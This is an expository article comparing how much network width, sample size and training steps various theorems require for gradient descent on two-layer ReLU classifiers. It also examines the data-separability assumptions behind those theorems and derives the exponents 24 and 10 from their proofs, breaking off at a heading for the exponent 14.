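# Network width, sample size and gradient steps required in theories of two-layer ReLU classifiers

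## The learning problem and the published comparison

A two-layer neural network classifier passes an input through one layer of hidden units, adds up their outputs with weights, and assigns the input to one of two classes by the sign of the sum. Gradient descent trains the network by changing its weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces a measure of error on a set of labelled examples. In practice this works well even when the network has far more weights than there are examples. This is puzzling because a network that large can also fit random labels, and one that has only memorised its training set should do badly on new data.

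From 2018 on, several groups of theorists set out to prove that gradient descent succeeds here. Their theorems guarantee that, with high probability, the trained network misclassifies at most a fraction ε of new examples (say, 0.01) if the network has enough hidden units (the width m), the training set has enough examples (n) and training runs for enough steps (T). The amounts that suffice vary widely between proofs; for the width, they range from ε^-14 down to a power of log(1/ε). These are all sufficient conditions, so a proof that needs ε^-14 hidden units does not show that a narrower network fails.

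### The network and its training

An input x is a vector of d numbers whose length is at most 1 (most of the papers fix it at exactly 1), and its label y is +1 or −1. Pairs (x, y) come independently from some unknown distribution, and the learner sees n of them. The network computes

f(x) = m^-β · Σ a_r σ(w_r · x), with r running from 1 to m.

Each hidden unit r has a weight vector w_r and an output sign a_r, which is +1 or −1. The activation σ is either the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z), or a smooth function such as the sigmoid or tanh. Training changes only the vectors w_r and keeps the signs a_r at their initial values. Fixing the signs simplifies the proofs, but the problem is still not easy because the trained weights are inside the non-linear σ.

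The factor m^-β sets the output scale. Most analyses take β = 1/2 because a sum of m terms with random signs has a typical size of √m. Dividing by √m therefore keeps the initial output roughly the same size at any width.

Training starts from random weights, usually Gaussian. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, also draw the signs at random, so they must show that the initial output is not too large on any training example. Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki (2019), in *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems*, avoid this step by creating the hidden units in pairs with identical starting weights and opposite signs. The two outputs in each pair cancel, so f(x) = 0 for every input at the start.

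The network errs on an example when y f(x) is negative; some of the papers also count zero as an error. Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of errors directly, because a tiny change in the weights almost never flips a prediction, so the error count is flat nearly everywhere and its gradient is zero. The papers therefore minimise the training-set average of the logistic loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) with z = y f(x), which is smooth and falls as z grows. At each of T steps, full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient of this average over all n examples and takes a step of size η against it. One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a single fresh example for each step and then discards it, so T = n.

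### From the loss back to the error

The theorems are about misclassification, and training is about the loss, so every proof needs a bridge between them. The derivative of the loss supplies it. Its negative is

−ℓ′(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(z)),

a number between 0 and 1 that is at least 1/2 whenever the network errs. Twice this number is thus at least 1 on every error and at least 0 otherwise, and averaging over the data distribution gives

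probability of error ≤ 2 × average of −ℓ′(y f(x)) ≤ 2 × average of ℓ(y f(x)).

The last inequality holds because −ℓ′(z) never exceeds ℓ(z). Reducing the average of −ℓ′ on new data to 0.005 is enough to guarantee an error of at most 1%.

The loss and −ℓ′ both bound the error, but one advantage of −ℓ′ is that it stays below 1, whereas a single bad mistake can make the loss arbitrarily large. At z = −3 the loss is about 3.05 and −ℓ′ is about 0.95. Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, call the average of −ℓ′ the surrogate error and treat it as a smoothed error count. Because −ℓ′ is bounded and changes slowly, its average on the training set stays close to its average on new data, provided the sample is large relative to the Rademacher complexity of the networks that training can reach, which measures how well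 those networks can fit random signs. The derivative is also a factor in the gradient of the loss, so the surrogate error limits how far each step can move the weights.

The number of steps depends on whether a bound controls the loss or its derivative. In one bound by Nitanda and colleagues, the squared surrogate error, averaged over T steps, falls like 1/T, so the surrogate error falls like 1/√T and reaching ε takes about ε^-2 steps. Their other bound controls the loss directly, and about ε^-1 steps suffice, up to logarithmic factors.

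### Why a wide network is nearly a linear model

The average loss is not a convex function of the weights. In general gradient descent on such a function can stall at a poor solution, and a proof has to rule this out. Nearly all the analyses do so in the same way, by comparing the network with its first-order expansion around the initial weights W₀:

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ⟨∇f(x; W₀), W − W₀⟩.

The gradient on the right depends on x and the random starting weights, but not on the weights as they change during training, so it gives a fixed list of features of x, called the neural tangent features. For a ReLU network with β = 1/2, hidden unit r contributes a_r x/√m if w_r · x is positive at the start, and zero otherwise. Because the right-hand side is linear in W and the logistic loss is convex in the output, the loss of the expansion is convex in W, and every local minimum is global.

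We still have to show that the expansion is accurate, which is easier when the network is wide. Suppose each weight vector moves a distance s in the direction that raises the output on x. Each active unit then adds about s/√m to the output, and about m/2 units are active, so the total change is of order s√m. To change the output by 1, each weight vector therefore only has to move a distance of order 1/√m, which shrinks as the width m grows.

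A ReLU unit departs from its linear approximation only if it switches between active and inactive. If its weights w_r move by at most s, it can switch on an input x of length 1 only if w_r · x starts within s of zero. Since w_r · x starts as a standard Gaussian variable, the fraction of units that can switch is at most about 0.8s on average, and Ji and Telgarsky show that it stays close to this for all training inputs at once. With s of order 1/√m, where m is the network width, hardly any units switch.

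For smooth activations the deviation comes from curvature instead, and Nitanda and colleagues bound it in a form that shows what "nearly convex" means. A smooth function L is convex if its tangent plane at any point Θ lies on or below the function at every other point Θ′. For the network's training loss they prove this up to an excess:

L(Θ) + ∇L(Θ) · (Θ′ − Θ) ≤ L(Θ′) + (K/m^β) · q · ‖Θ′ − Θ‖²,

where K bounds the second derivative of the activation and q is the surrogate error on the training set. The excess shrinks as the fit improves. A rough count shows that it shrinks with width too. Changing the output by 1 takes a movement of order m^(β−1) per unit, so the squared distance over all m units is of order m^(2β−1), and the excess is of order m^(β−1). That goes to zero for any β below 1. At β = 1 it does not, and convergence proofs for that scaling rest on a different argument, which follows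 the distribution of the hidden units as a whole.

Training in which the weights move this little is called the linearised regime. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two inputs' neural tangent features, usually in the limit of infinite width, and much of the literature uses that name for the whole approach. Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, use the same two observations in their proof: near its random initialisation, a ReLU network is almost linear in its weights and its loss is almost convex. The theorems are therefore limited to networks that behave much like linear classifiers on random features. At the end of their paper, Ji and Telgarsky list as an open question whether gradient descent learns something more once the weights move further.

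### Reading Ω, Θ and the tilde

The requirements are in asymptotic notation, which keeps the rate of growth and drops constant factors. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definitions. A quantity is O(g) if it is at most some constant times g, Ω(g) if it is at least some positive constant times g, and Θ(g) if it is both. A tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors are also omitted. "Polylog" means a fixed power of a logarithm.

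In these theorems, "m = Ω(ε^-1)" means that the guarantee holds for any width m above C/ε, where C is a constant that does not depend on ε. This sufficient condition is easy to misread as a lower bound on the width that learning requires.

Nitanda and colleagues summarize one width as Θ̃(ε^-3/2), where the tilde omits a logarithmic factor. The full expression is Θ(ε^-3/2 log(1/ε)). At ε = 0.01, the power is 1,000 and the logarithm is about 4.6, so with a constant of 1 the width is about 4,600. Because the width is given as Θ rather than Ω, the theorem covers only widths of about that size and does not extend to much wider networks.

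### The comparison as of early 2020

The 2020 version of the paper by Nitanda and colleagues includes a table that compares its requirements with those of five other papers. Four of these appear above, and the fifth is *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018).

| Analysis | Activation | Separability | Deep | Width m | Examples n | Steps T |
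|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | ReLU | smooth target | yes | Ω̃(ε^-10) | Ω(ε^-4) | Θ̃(ε^-2) |
| Cao and Gu, gradient descent | ReLU | ReLU network | yes | Ω̃(ε^-14) | Ω̃(ε^-4) | Θ̃(ε^-2) |
| Cao and Gu, SGD | ReLU | ReLU network | yes | Ω̃(ε^-14) | Ω̃(ε^-2) | Θ̃(ε^-2) |
| Ji and Telgarsky | ReLU | neural tangent | no | Ω(polylog(n, 1/ε)) | Ω̃(ε^-2) | Θ(ε^-1) |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU | neural tangent | yes | Ω(polylog(n, 1/ε)) | Ω̃(ε^-2) | Θ(ε^-1) |
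| Nitanda and colleagues, narrower setting | smooth | neural tangent | no | Ω(ε^-1) | Ω̃(ε^-4) | Θ(ε^-2) |
| Nitanda and colleagues, setting with fewer examples | smooth | neural tangent | no | Θ̃(ε^-3/2) | Ω̃(ε^-2) | Θ̃(ε^-1) |

The separability column gives the kind of function assumed to separate the two classes. "Deep" marks papers whose results also cover networks with more than one hidden layer, but the figures are for the two-layer case.

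The two papers by Cao and Gu are easy to confuse because they are cited under inconsistent labels. Nitanda and colleagues cite the gradient descent paper, which appeared in February 2019, as 2019a and the SGD paper, which appeared in May, as 2019b. In the gradient descent paper itself, "2019a" refers to the SGD paper. Chen and colleagues date the gradient descent paper 2020 and the SGD paper 2019. The algorithm is the safest way to tell the two papers apart.

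The training algorithm also matters for the comparison. The original caption describes all the rows as results about gradient descent, but the second Cao and Gu row and the two-layer theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues are about one-pass SGD. Another comparison table, in Chen and colleagues, has a separate column for the algorithm, which seems better.

The Allen-Zhu row is less trustworthy than the others. The table's exponent of 10 does not appear in their two-layer theorem, which gives the width only as some polynomial in 1/ε. The theorem puts the number of steps at order ε^-2. Since SGD uses one example per step, it also needs at most order ε^-2 examples, well below the ε^-4 in the table. The theorem bounds the expected loss relative to the best function in a reference class, so deriving a bound on classification error takes a further step.

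With every constant set to 1 and the factors under the tildes ignored, the width column comes to the following.

| Width condition | Analysis | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε^-14 | Cao and Gu, gradient descent; Cao and Gu, SGD | 10^14 | 10^28 |
| ε^-10 | Allen-Zhu and colleagues | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| ε^-3/2 | Nitanda and colleagues, fewer examples | 32 | 1,000 |
| ε^-1 | Nitanda and colleagues, narrower | 10 | 100 |
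| ln(n/δ) + ln(1/ε)² | Ji and Telgarsky | 15 | 35 |

The last row uses Ji and Telgarsky's expression for their polylogarithmic width, with n = ε^-2 and a failure probability δ of 0.01. Chen and colleagues also have a polylogarithmic width, with different powers of the logarithms.

Nobody could build the networks in the first row. At ε = 0.1, storing one four-byte number for each hidden unit would take 400 terabytes, and the entry of 10^28 units exceeds the number of atoms in a human body. Whether the networks in the bottom rows could be trained on a laptop depends on the constants. Ji and Telgarsky state theirs, which includes a factor of 4,096. The table does show how the required widths grow as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.1, the logarithmic condition requires slightly more units than ε^-1, but at ε = 0.001 it requires about 66, compared with 1,000 for ε^-1.

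The two settings of Nitanda and colleagues also show why the width column has to be read together with the sample sizes and step counts. At ε = 0.01, again with constants of 1 and without logarithms, the narrower network has 100 hidden units but needs 10^8 examples and 10,000 steps, while the wider one has 1,000 units and needs 10,000 examples and 100 steps. The 100-unit figure also assumes β = 0, which leaves the sum over hidden units unscaled. The general width condition for the narrower setting is ε^(-1/(1−β)), which becomes ε^-2, or 10,000 units, at the more common β = 1/2.

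This comparison reflects results as of early 2020. Ji and Telgarsky already remark that about ε^-1 examples suffice for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, rather than the ε^-2 in the table, though with large constants and a more complicated bound. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later makes ε^-1 the main result for two-layer networks, and *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does the same for deeper networks.

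## What each analysis assumes about the data

Each analysis must assume some relation between inputs and labels. If the labels were coin flips unrelated to the inputs, every classifier would err on half of all new examples, regardless of network width or sample size. The separability column of the comparison table names these assumptions in two or three words, too few to show how they differ or how closely some of them are related.

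### A smooth target network

Allen-Zhu and colleagues compare the trained network with a smaller, unknown network, the target. With a single output it has the form

f*(x) = Σ a_i φ_i(u_i · x) (v_i · x), with i running from 1 to p.

The vectors u_i and v_i have length 1, the coefficients a_i lie between −1 and 1, and each φ_i has a power series c₀ + c₁z + c₂z² + …. The last coordinate of every input equals 1/2, so if each v_i is the unit vector along that coordinate, the target is an ordinary two-layer network with activations φ_i, up to a factor of 1/2.

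The number of examples required depends on a complexity measure, a large constant times the sum of (k+1)^1.75 |c_k| over all k. This measure stays bounded for the sine, the exponential, the sigmoid, tanh and low-degree polynomials. The required width depends on a second, larger measure that grows as ε shrinks. The ReLU has no such power series because it has a kink at zero, so the theorem does not directly cover ReLU targets. Smooth functions can approximate the ReLU to within ε, but the known ones have complexity 2^O(1/ε).

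The target may misclassify some examples. If its expected loss is OPT, the theorem bounds the expected loss of the trained network by OPT + ε, so "separability" describes the assumption only loosely. OPT can be made small if the target separates the classes. Suppose y f*(x) ≥ κ on every example. Repeating each of the target's units k times multiplies its output by k, and the logistic loss is then at most exp(−kκ), which is below ε once k exceeds log(1/ε)/κ. With noisy labels, OPT stays positive. If noise flips 5% of the labels at random, no function has an expected logistic loss below about 0.2. The error is at most twice the loss, so the resulting bound on the error is no better than about 40%.

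### Separation by random ReLU features

Cao and Gu assume that an infinitely wide ReLU network with random hidden weights separates the classes. There must be a function c, with values between −1 and 1, such that every example satisfies

y · E_w[c(w) max(0, w · x)] ≥ γ,

where w is a standard Gaussian vector. Here c(w) is the output weight of the hidden unit whose weight vector is w. The derivative of a network's output with respect to an output weight is, up to scale, max(0, w · x), so the separating features are gradients of the second layer. This is a little odd, because the algorithm in the paper trains the hidden layers and leaves the output weights fixed.

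Cao and Gu note that their assumption is strictly weaker than linear separability. If a unit vector u separates the data with margin γ₀, so that y u · x ≥ γ₀ on every example, then setting c(w) to the sign of w · u satisfies their assumption with margin γ₀/√(2π), about 0.4γ₀.

They also prove their theorem under a second assumption, separation by the conjugate kernel. In a network with L hidden layers, this kernel compares two inputs by the outputs of random hidden units in layer L − 1. With one hidden layer, layer 0 is the input itself, so the assumption reduces to linear separability.

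### Separation by neural tangent features

Nitanda and colleagues and Ji and Telgarsky use the gradients of the first layer, which is the layer that gradient descent trains. They assume that there is a function v, assigning to each possible starting weight vector w a vector v(w) of length at most 1, such that every example satisfies

y · E_w[σ′(w · x) (v(w) · x)] ≥ γ.

For the ReLU, σ′(w · x) is 1 if the unit is active on x and 0 otherwise. Ji and Telgarsky assume w is Gaussian. Nitanda and colleagues use a smooth σ and allow any starting distribution with sufficiently thin tails.

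The vector v(w) is a direction in which to move a hidden unit that starts at w, and units with a negative output sign move the opposite way. If the condition holds, these moves together push the output towards the correct label on every example, by an average of at least γ per unit.

The condition is about infinitely many units, but it implies a similar condition for a finite network. If β = 1/2 and each unit r moves by a_r v(w_r)/√m, the combined move has length at most 1, and the first-order change in y f(x) is an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1, each with mean at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such an average is likely to be from its mean, shows that 8 ln(n/δ)/γ² units are enough to keep a margin of γ/2 on all n training examples with probability at least 1 − δ.

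This rules out stalling near the start. Let q be the surrogate error on the training set. Along the combined move, the loss falls at a rate of at least γq/2, because each example contributes its −ℓ′ times the change in y f(x). The move has length at most 1, so the gradient has length at least γq/2 and cannot vanish while q is large. Cao and Gu base their proof on a similar inequality, with a general constant B in place of γ/2. They show that, at fixed depth, either of their assumptions gives a B that is proportional to γ and independent of n.

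Ji and Telgarsky need to bound the length of v(w) for every w because their proof has to keep every unit close to its starting point. Kernel methods usually bound only the average squared length, which would let a few units move very far.

The same bound limits the margin γ. Since ‖v(w)‖ ≤ 1 and ‖x‖ = 1, the product v(w) · x is at most 1, and a ReLU unit with Gaussian weights is active on x with probability 1/2, so γ is at most 1/2. For a single example, v(w) = yx achieves this value. For smooth activations the upper limit is the largest slope of σ, which is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh. A margin of 0.2 is therefore close to the maximum for a sigmoid network but far from it for a tanh network.

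### How large the margin is

If the data are linearly separable, v(w) can be the separating unit vector u for every w. A randomly initialized ReLU unit is active on any given input with probability 1/2, so the margin is at least half the linear margin.

For other data, Ji and Telgarsky start from the kernel margin γ₁, the best margin when v has to satisfy only the average bound. It equals the minimum of

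√(Σ q_i q_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j))

over all non-negative weights q_i that sum to 1, where K(x, x′) = (x · x′)(π − arccos(x · x′))/(2π) is the NTK of the first layer. Geometrically, γ₁ is the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the training examples' features, each multiplied by its label. The closest point of the hull is itself a separator, with margin γ₁². As a weighted average of vectors of length at most 1, it also satisfies the stricter bound at every w. Hence γ₁² ≤ γ ≤ γ₁.

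On a finite training set without parallel inputs, the margin γ is always positive. If x_i is at least θ away from both x_j and −x_j for every pair of inputs, Ji and Telgarsky obtain γ ≥ θ/(100n³) from an eigenvalue bound by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. For θ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only 10^-12. They can replace n with the number of support vectors, the examples that determine the separator, which may be much smaller.

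Opposite inputs count as parallel, and they cause difficulty for a ReLU network without bias terms. Let g(x) be the expectation in the condition, without the factor y. The units that are inactive on x are active on −x, so g(x) − g(−x) = x · E_w[v(w)], which is linear in x. If x and −x always have opposite labels, the tangent features can separate the classes only when a linear classifier can. For example, the parity of three ±1 coordinates has margin zero because it gives x and −x opposite labels and no linear classifier can compute it.

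A constant extra input coordinate removes this obstacle. Nitanda and colleagues let v change only the weight on that coordinate, and the condition then becomes separation by an infinitely wide network with activation σ′ and bounded output weights. They consider this assumption reasonable because such networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. But approximation results do not specify how large the output weights must be, and when those weights are bounded, a complicated class boundary may leave a margin too small to be useful.

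With random labels, γ₁ is at most √(5/n) with probability at least 0.9. Giving every example the weight 1/n in the formula for γ₁ yields an upper bound. The terms with i ≠ j average to zero over random labels, and K(x, x) = 1/2, so the expected value under the square root is 1/(2n). By Markov's inequality, the value is at most ten times that with probability at least 0.9. Ji and Telgarsky print the bound as 1/√(20n), apparently because they divided by ten instead of multiplying. Their constant is too small, since γ₁ equals 1/√(2n) under every labelling when the inputs are mutually orthogonal, but the 1/√n rate still holds.

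For 10,000 randomly labelled examples, γ is at most about 0.022 with probability 0.9. Ji and Telgarsky's test error bound has a term larger than 1/(γ²√n), which here exceeds √n/5 = 20. Since test error can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information, as it should for random labels. When the labels depend on the inputs, γ can stay fixed as n grows, although it may still shrink as the dimension grows, as it does on noisy XOR data.

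### A positive smallest eigenvalue

Much of the related work on regression makes an assumption that does not involve the labels at all. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, train a two-layer ReLU network on the squared loss. They form the n × n matrix H with entries K(x_i, x_j) and assume that its smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive. Equivalently,

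ξᵀHξ ≥ λ₀‖ξ‖² for every vector ξ of n real numbers.

The tangent features of the n inputs are then linearly independent, so a linear model on them can fit any labels whatsoever.

λ₀ is zero if the sample contains the same input twice, and below 0.02 if any two inputs are only 0.1 radians apart. Adding examples can lower λ₀ but never raise it, whereas the margin of a distribution does not depend on the sample.

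Proposition 1 of Nitanda and colleagues relates this condition to separation, in both directions. Suppose first that λ₀ > 0. Let ω solve Hω = y, and let v be the sum of the training inputs' features, weighted by ω_j. Then v separates every training example with margin exactly 1, but it may be too long to be admissible. Since ω has length at most √n/λ₀, v(w) has length at most nK₁/λ₀, where K₁ is the largest slope of the activation. Dividing v by this bound makes it admissible and leaves a margin of λ₀/(nK₁). For the ReLU, K₁ is 1 and λ₀ is at most 1/2, so this margin never exceeds 1/(2n).

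Now suppose that the classes are separable with margin γ, and take a vector of the form ξ_i = α_i y_i with all α_i ≥ 0. Then ξᵀHξ is the average over w of the squared length of Σ ξ_i σ′(w · x_i) x_i. Projecting onto v(w) can only shorten this vector, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. So

ξᵀHξ ≥ (Σ α_i γ)² ≥ γ²‖ξ‖².

This condition requires H to be positive, with constant γ², only on vectors whose signs agree with the labels. These vectors form a cone, one of the 2^n orthants of the space, which with 20 examples contains about a millionth of all directions. If an input appears twice, H is singular in the direction (1, −1). This does not affect separation if the two copies have the same label, because the direction lies outside the cone. If they have opposite labels, the direction is in the cone and separation fails.

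Positivity on the cone is enough for the logistic loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output f(x_i) is y_i ℓ′(y_i f(x_i)), which always has the sign of −y_i because ℓ′ is negative. The negative gradient with respect to the n outputs therefore lies in the cone at every step of gradient descent.

With the squared loss, the direction ξ has entries y_i − f(x_i), and an entry changes sign when the output overshoots its target. For example, two nearly identical inputs might have regression targets 0.4 and 0.8 while the network outputs 0.6 on both. The residuals are then −0.2 and 0.2, a multiple of (−1, 1), so ξᵀHξ is almost zero and gradient descent makes hardly any progress. A regression proof has to exclude such cases, so it needs ξᵀHξ to be positive for every nonzero ξ. This condition gives fast convergence, with each step multiplying the loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. The logistic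 loss has no comparable guarantee, because it approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit.

These regression theorems require large widths. Arora and colleagues restate a theorem by Du and colleagues that requires width of order n^6/λ₀^4, ignoring the dependence on δ and the size of the initial weights. Their own theorem, which predicts the training error at each step to within ε, requires n^7/(λ₀^4 ε²). Nitanda and colleagues also list a result with n^4. When n is of order ε^-2, as in several rows of the comparison table, n^6 becomes ε^-12.

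A rough calculation shows where such powers come from. The vector of residuals starts with length of order √n and shrinks at a rate set by λ₀. Over training, each weight vector moves a distance s of order at most n/(λ₀√m). For each input, up to a fraction s of the hidden units then switch between active and inactive, so every entry of H changes by up to order s and its eigenvalues change by up to order ns. To keep the change in eigenvalues below λ₀, the width m must be of order n^4/λ₀^4. A cruder estimate, which adds up the changes in all n² entries, replaces ns with n²s and gives n^6/λ₀^4.

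The weaker assumption seems to be only part of the reason that the widths for classification are much smaller, although Nitanda and colleagues attribute the difference to it. When they replace the margin with λ₀/n in their own training theorem, the width at β = 0 becomes n/(λ₀ε). Relying on positivity in their proof thus multiplies the width by a single factor of n/λ₀. The other powers of n come from the squared-loss argument, which has to keep every eigenvalue of H away from zero throughout training.

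### Allowing some examples on the wrong side

The margin conditions above apply to every example, so a single duplicate of an input with the wrong label violates them. Chen and colleagues relax this by requiring a margin of γ on all but a fraction r of the training examples. Their separator has total length 1 and may use the gradients of all layers at the actual random weights.

To bring the loss on the well-separated examples below ε, the proof multiplies the separator by a factor R of order (√log(n/δ) + log(1/ε))/γ. The output on a misclassified example may then be wrong by an amount of order R, and the logistic loss grows linearly with the size of the mistake. The average training loss of the linear model is therefore at most ε plus a term of order rR. For a final error near ε, the fraction r must be of order ε, up to logarithms. The relaxation therefore covers a few outliers but not a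 constant rate of label noise. For example, if 5% of the training examples are on the wrong side, it does not guarantee 1% error.

Chen and colleagues also consider a condition that only requires inputs with different labels to be at least a fixed distance apart, so duplicates with the same label are allowed. The linear model can still fit the training set under this condition, but R grows like n^(3/2) and the width like n^12 at fixed depth. The bounds on test error become vacuous because randomly labelled data can also satisfy the condition.

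### Which assumptions imply which

The implications below are for two-layer ReLU networks and inputs of length 1.

| If the data satisfy | they also satisfy | with |
|---|---|---|
| linear separation, margin γ₀ | separation by random ReLU features | margin γ₀/√(2π) |
| linear separation, margin γ₀ | separation by neural tangent features | margin γ₀/2 |
| separation by random ReLU features, margin γ | separation by neural tangent features | margin γ/√d |
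| separation by a smooth target | separation by neural tangent features | a margin that depends on the target's complexity |
| distance θ between each input and every other input or its negative | λ₀ > 0 | λ₀ ≥ θ/(100n²) |
| λ₀ > 0 | separation of the training set by neural tangent features | margin λ₀/n |
| separation by neural tangent features, margin γ | positivity of H on the label cone | constant γ² |

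The third row follows because the ReLU output max(0, w · x) is the inner product of w with the tangent feature of x. So c(w)w could serve as v(w), except that its length is typically about √d. Whether a unit is active depends only on the direction of w, so we can average c(w)‖w‖ over all vectors with the same direction. This average is at most √d, and dividing by √d makes the separator admissible.

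For the smooth target, the expansion of K(x, x′) in powers of x · x′ has positive coefficients at degree one and at every even degree, so the kernel's function space contains all polynomial terms of those degrees. In the setting of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, one input coordinate is constant, and multiplying an odd-degree term by it makes the degree even. Every term of the target is then in the space, their norms have a finite sum, and γ₁ is positive. Arora and colleagues use the same kernel to show that gradient descent learns a class of smooth functions, and they require less smoothness than Allen-Zhu and colleagues do.

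Conversely, separation does not imply λ₀ > 0, as the duplicated input shows. On a finite training set, separation by tangent features does imply separation by random ReLU features. Separation by either kind of feature fails exactly when some weighted sum of the label-signed features is zero for almost all w. The tangent sum is the gradient of the ReLU sum with respect to w, so if one is zero for almost all w, the other is too. None of these papers bounds the loss of margin. A smooth target can also approximate any tangent separator, because polynomials approximate continuous functions on the sphere, but the papers contain no useful bound on the target's complexity.

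The third row matters most for comparing widths. If the data satisfy Cao and Gu's random-feature assumption, Ji and Telgarsky's two-layer theorem also applies, with margin γ/√d. This margin multiplies the required width by d^4 but adds no power of 1/ε. For two-layer networks, the drop in width from ε^-14 to a power of log(1/ε) therefore does not depend on a more restrictive assumption about the data.

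## Analyses in which the width grows as a power of the inverse error

Cao and Gu's assumption about the data does not explain the exponent of 14 in their width, which must come from the proof.

The early ReLU analyses all compare the network with a linear model in which each hidden unit stays active on the inputs that activated it at the start of training and inactive on the rest. The error of this approximation adds a term to their bounds. To guarantee a classification error of ε, the proofs must make this term smaller than ε or a power of ε. For ReLU networks, their estimates of the term shrink only slowly as the width grows.

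### What the ReLU theorems state

*Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (Li and Liang, 2018) trains a two-layer ReLU network with minibatch SGD, which averages the gradient over a fresh batch of examples at each step. The data have k classes, each a mixture of l components, such as the different ways of writing the digit 1. Components of different classes are at least a distance θ apart, and each component has a diameter of at most θ/(8l). The classes need not be linearly separable.

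In their main theorem, the width, batch size and number of steps are unspecified polynomials in k, l, 1/θ and 1/ε. The powers appear only in the last lines of the proof, where the width is k^20 l^20/(θ^12 ε^24) and the number of steps is k^10 l^10/(θ^6 ε^12), up to logarithms. Nitanda and colleagues quote both powers of ε correctly in their discussion of related work, but equate the number of examples with the number of steps, although each step uses a batch of about ε^-12 examples.

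Allen-Zhu and colleagues also require a width polynomial in the inverse error, without specifying the exponent, and they bound the expected loss averaged over all steps. Cao and Gu give an exponent of 14, and their guarantee holds for at least one of the networks that gradient descent passes through.

| Analysis | Algorithm | Width in the theorem | Width from the proof | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
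| Li and Liang | minibatch SGD | polynomial in 1/ε | ε^-24 | ε^-12 |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | SGD, one example per step | polynomial in 1/ε | ε^-10 | ε^-2 |
| Cao and Gu | full-batch gradient descent | ε^-14 | ε^-14 | ε^-2 |

The calculations below leave out logarithms and treat k, l, θ and the margin γ as constants, except where these symbols appear.

### The exponent 24

Let v be the probability of the component on which the network does worst, times the average probability that the network gives to wrong labels on that component. Li and Liang show that, as long as v is large, a constant fraction of the hidden units has a gradient of order v. A step of size η then lowers the loss by about ηmv². Since the loss starts at order 1, v can stay large for at most about 1/(ηmv²) steps.

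In each step a unit's weights move by at most order η, so over the whole of training they move by at most about 1/(mv²). The initial weights have variance 1/m, which gives w_r · x a typical size of 1/√m at the start. The fraction of units that can switch between active and inactive on a given input is therefore about

(1/(mv²)) / (1/√m) = 1/(v²√m).

The switched units can reduce progress by up to ηm times this fraction. For the loss to keep falling, the fraction must stay below v², which requires m > v^-8.

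The remaining factor of 3 in the exponent comes from translating v into a classification error. If the average probability of wrong labels on a component is at most ε², that probability exceeds ε on at most a fraction ε of the component's examples, and the network can misclassify only those. This accounts for two powers of ε. Li and Liang also set aside all components whose own probability is below about ε, which adds the third. So v is at least of order ε³ while the error exceeds ε, and v^-8 becomes ε^-24. The step size has to be at most about v²/m, so the number of steps is v^-4, or ε^-12.

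This translation gives a weaker bound than necessary. Whenever the network misclassifies an example, the wrong labels have a total probability of at least 1/2. If the error exceeds ε, the average of this total over all the data is at least ε/2, and at least one of the kl components contributes ε/(2kl) or more. That makes v of order ε, and the rest of the argument gives a width of ε^-8 and a step count of ε^-4.

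Li and Liang's experiments need far fewer steps than ε^-12, which is about 2 × 10^20 for an error of 2%. On synthetic data with ten classes of two components each, 400 steps with batches of 16 examples bring the test accuracy close to 100%. Fewer than a tenth of the hidden units change their activation pattern. The experiments support the proof's description of training, in that the number of steps to reach 98% accuracy hardly depends on the width, and the distance the weights move, relative to their initial size, falls like 1/√m.

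### The exponent 10

Allen-Zhu and colleagues give the output weights a typical size of order ε, so that the random output at the start is itself below ε. The hidden weights again have variance 1/m. The step size is about 1/(εm), and training takes ε^-2 steps. From these choices we can recover the exponent in the table:

- The gradient of each hidden unit has length of order ε, so over T steps its weights move by at most about ηTε = ε^-2/m.
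- Compared with the typical size 1/√m of w_r · x, this lets a fraction ε^-2/√m of the units switch, or ε^-2 √m units in all.
- Each switched unit changes the output by at most about ε · ε^-2/m = ε^-1/m. The network and its linear model can therefore differ by ε^-3/√m.
- The derivative of the loss changes by up to the same amount. This changes each unit's gradient by ε^-2/√m, and the changes sum to ε^-2 √m over all m units.

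The linear model has a convex loss, so the usual argument for SGD applies to it, with one correction because the steps follow the gradient of the real network. The correction is the summed gradient error times the distance between a unit's weights and their target. That distance is at most about ε^-2/m, and the product is ε^-4/√m. The product adds to the loss, so it must be below ε, which requires m > ε^-10.

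This holds if the target's second complexity measure, which governs the width, grows no faster than 1/ε, as is the case for the sine, the exponential and low-degree polynomials. For the sigmoid and tanh, Allen-Zhu and colleagues give only an unspecified polynomial in 1/ε, whose exponent may be larger than 10. The comparison table's figure of ε^-4 examples also comes from the proof.

The small output weights increase the required width because they force the hidden weights to move further. If the hidden units started in pairs with opposite signs, as in Nitanda and colleagues, the initial output would be zero and the output weights could have size 1. The same calculation would then give a width that grows as ε^-8.

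### The exponent 14

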